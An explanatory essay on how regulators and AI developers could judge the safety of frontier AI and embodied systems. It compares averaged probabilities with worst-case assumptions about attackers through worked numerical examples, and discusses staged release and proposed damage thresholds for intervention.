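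OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a goal to work towards. OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity is a single number, but it isn't a probability of harm, because two models with the same perplexity could have very different safeguards and attract very different attackers.

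### Averages for the weather, worst cases for attackers

Engineers can use probabilities for some parts of a problem and worst cases for others. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose this for driverless cars, robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. Analysts would assign a probability distribution to conditions that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather. For conditions that do depend on it, such as the behaviour of people trying to defeat its safety measures, they would assume the worst that is possible within limits based on laws, regulations and knowledge of the field.

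Suppose a delivery robot makes 90% of its trips in dry weather and 10% in rain, and people may interfere with it in three ways, called A, B and C. The chance that a trip ends in an accident is:

| | Dry | Rain | Average over the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| A | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| B | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.165% |
| C | 2% | 5% | 2.3% |

A regulator allows accidents on at most 0.2% of trips and excludes C because it requires rare equipment. The worst remaining case is B on every trip, which gives 0.165%, so the robot passes. If the regulator had assumed the worst weather as well, the figure would have been 1.2% and the robot would have failed.

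This assumes that the saboteur chooses between A and B without knowing the weather. A saboteur who knows the weather will choose A on dry days and B on wet ones. The accident rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.2%, or 0.21%, and the robot fails. As in Brown and Cox's two-target example, the analyst has to consider what the attacker can find out before choosing.

The exclusion of C also contains a hidden judgement of probability. If C happens on a share s of trips and B on all the others, the accident rate is

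0.165% + s × 2.135%,

which is above 0.2% once s is above about 1.6%. The regulator doesn't need an exact figure for s, but it needs evidence that s is below 1.6%. If nobody knew how much damage C could do, the regulator would have to assume an accident every time, and s would have to be below about 0.035%.

He and his colleagues want developers to prove that a system's overall failure rate is below a threshold. Where possible, the developer would prove mathematically that the system is safe in some situations, then estimate the risk in the rest by simulation. The developer then adds allowances to the simulated failure rate for three sources of error: chance variation in the sample, differences between the simulated and real system, and differences between the simulated and real surroundings. If the simulated rate is 0.05% and the allowances are 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.06%, the total is 0.18%,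 which is below a threshold of 0.2%. For an AI system with adaptive users, the allowance for the surroundings is the hardest to justify.

The proposal is a research plan, and it leaves out hardware attacks, malware and other security problems. But companies already set limits on the attackers they plan for. Signatories of the EU's code must name the kinds of attacker their security should withstand. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers teams with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A company could also state its limit in hours of expert effort, which testers can measure, but it would still need a reason to think few attackers will spend longer.

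### What caution costs and what one number hides

A worst-case rule can cost much more when it keeps a useful system off the market than when it leads a company to buy a $2 million safeguard. Suppose a chatbot would bring benefits worth $20 million a year and has between a 0.05% and a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is between $0.5 million and $50 million, and the break-even probability is 2%. A regulator who uses only the highest probability will ban the chatbot. If the true probability is 0.05%, the ban costs the public $19.5 million a year. With the same range of probabilities, a company that buys the $2 million safeguard would overspend by at most $1.5 million.

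Requiring proof that a system can never fail would have even greater drawbacks. He and colleagues know of no driverless car shown to be crash-free on real roads. A regulator who insisted on such proof would have kept Waymo's cars off the road, even though they have injury crashes far less often than human drivers. Other industries accept a small failure rate. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour.

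The EU's code includes the compromise of releasing a model to a few users and expanding access as monitoring results come in. If a tenth of the users bring a tenth of both the benefits and the possible loss, the chatbot's expected net cost can't exceed $3 million a year, compared with $30 million for a full release. The company also collects data that may narrow the range, but an attacker who waits for the full release won't appear in those data.

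Worst-case rules also depend on the threshold someone chooses. Anthropic has proposed a US law under which the government could block an advanced model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and only if the damage could exceed $1 billion or the number of people killed or badly hurt could exceed 50. As PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out, a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not meet that threshold. A 10% chance of losing $900 million is an expected loss of $90 million, while a 0.1% chance of losing $1.1 billion is an expected loss of $1.1 million. If both risks counted as foreseeable and imminent, and nobody was hurt, the government could act only on the one with the smaller expected loss. An explicit threshold does let everyone see the limit and argue about it.

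A single probability can hide this kind of choice. If the robot's maker advertised an accident rate of 0.165%, customers would not know that the figure excludes C. The same can happen when a company reduces a range to one number. For a range of 0.05% to 5%, the ordinary average of the two ends is about 2.5%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.5%. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by powers of ten. A company considering a safeguard with a break-even probability of 1% would buy it if it used the ordinary average, but not if it used the geometric mean. If the company published the whole range and the 1% threshold, readers could see that the evidence had not settled the decision.
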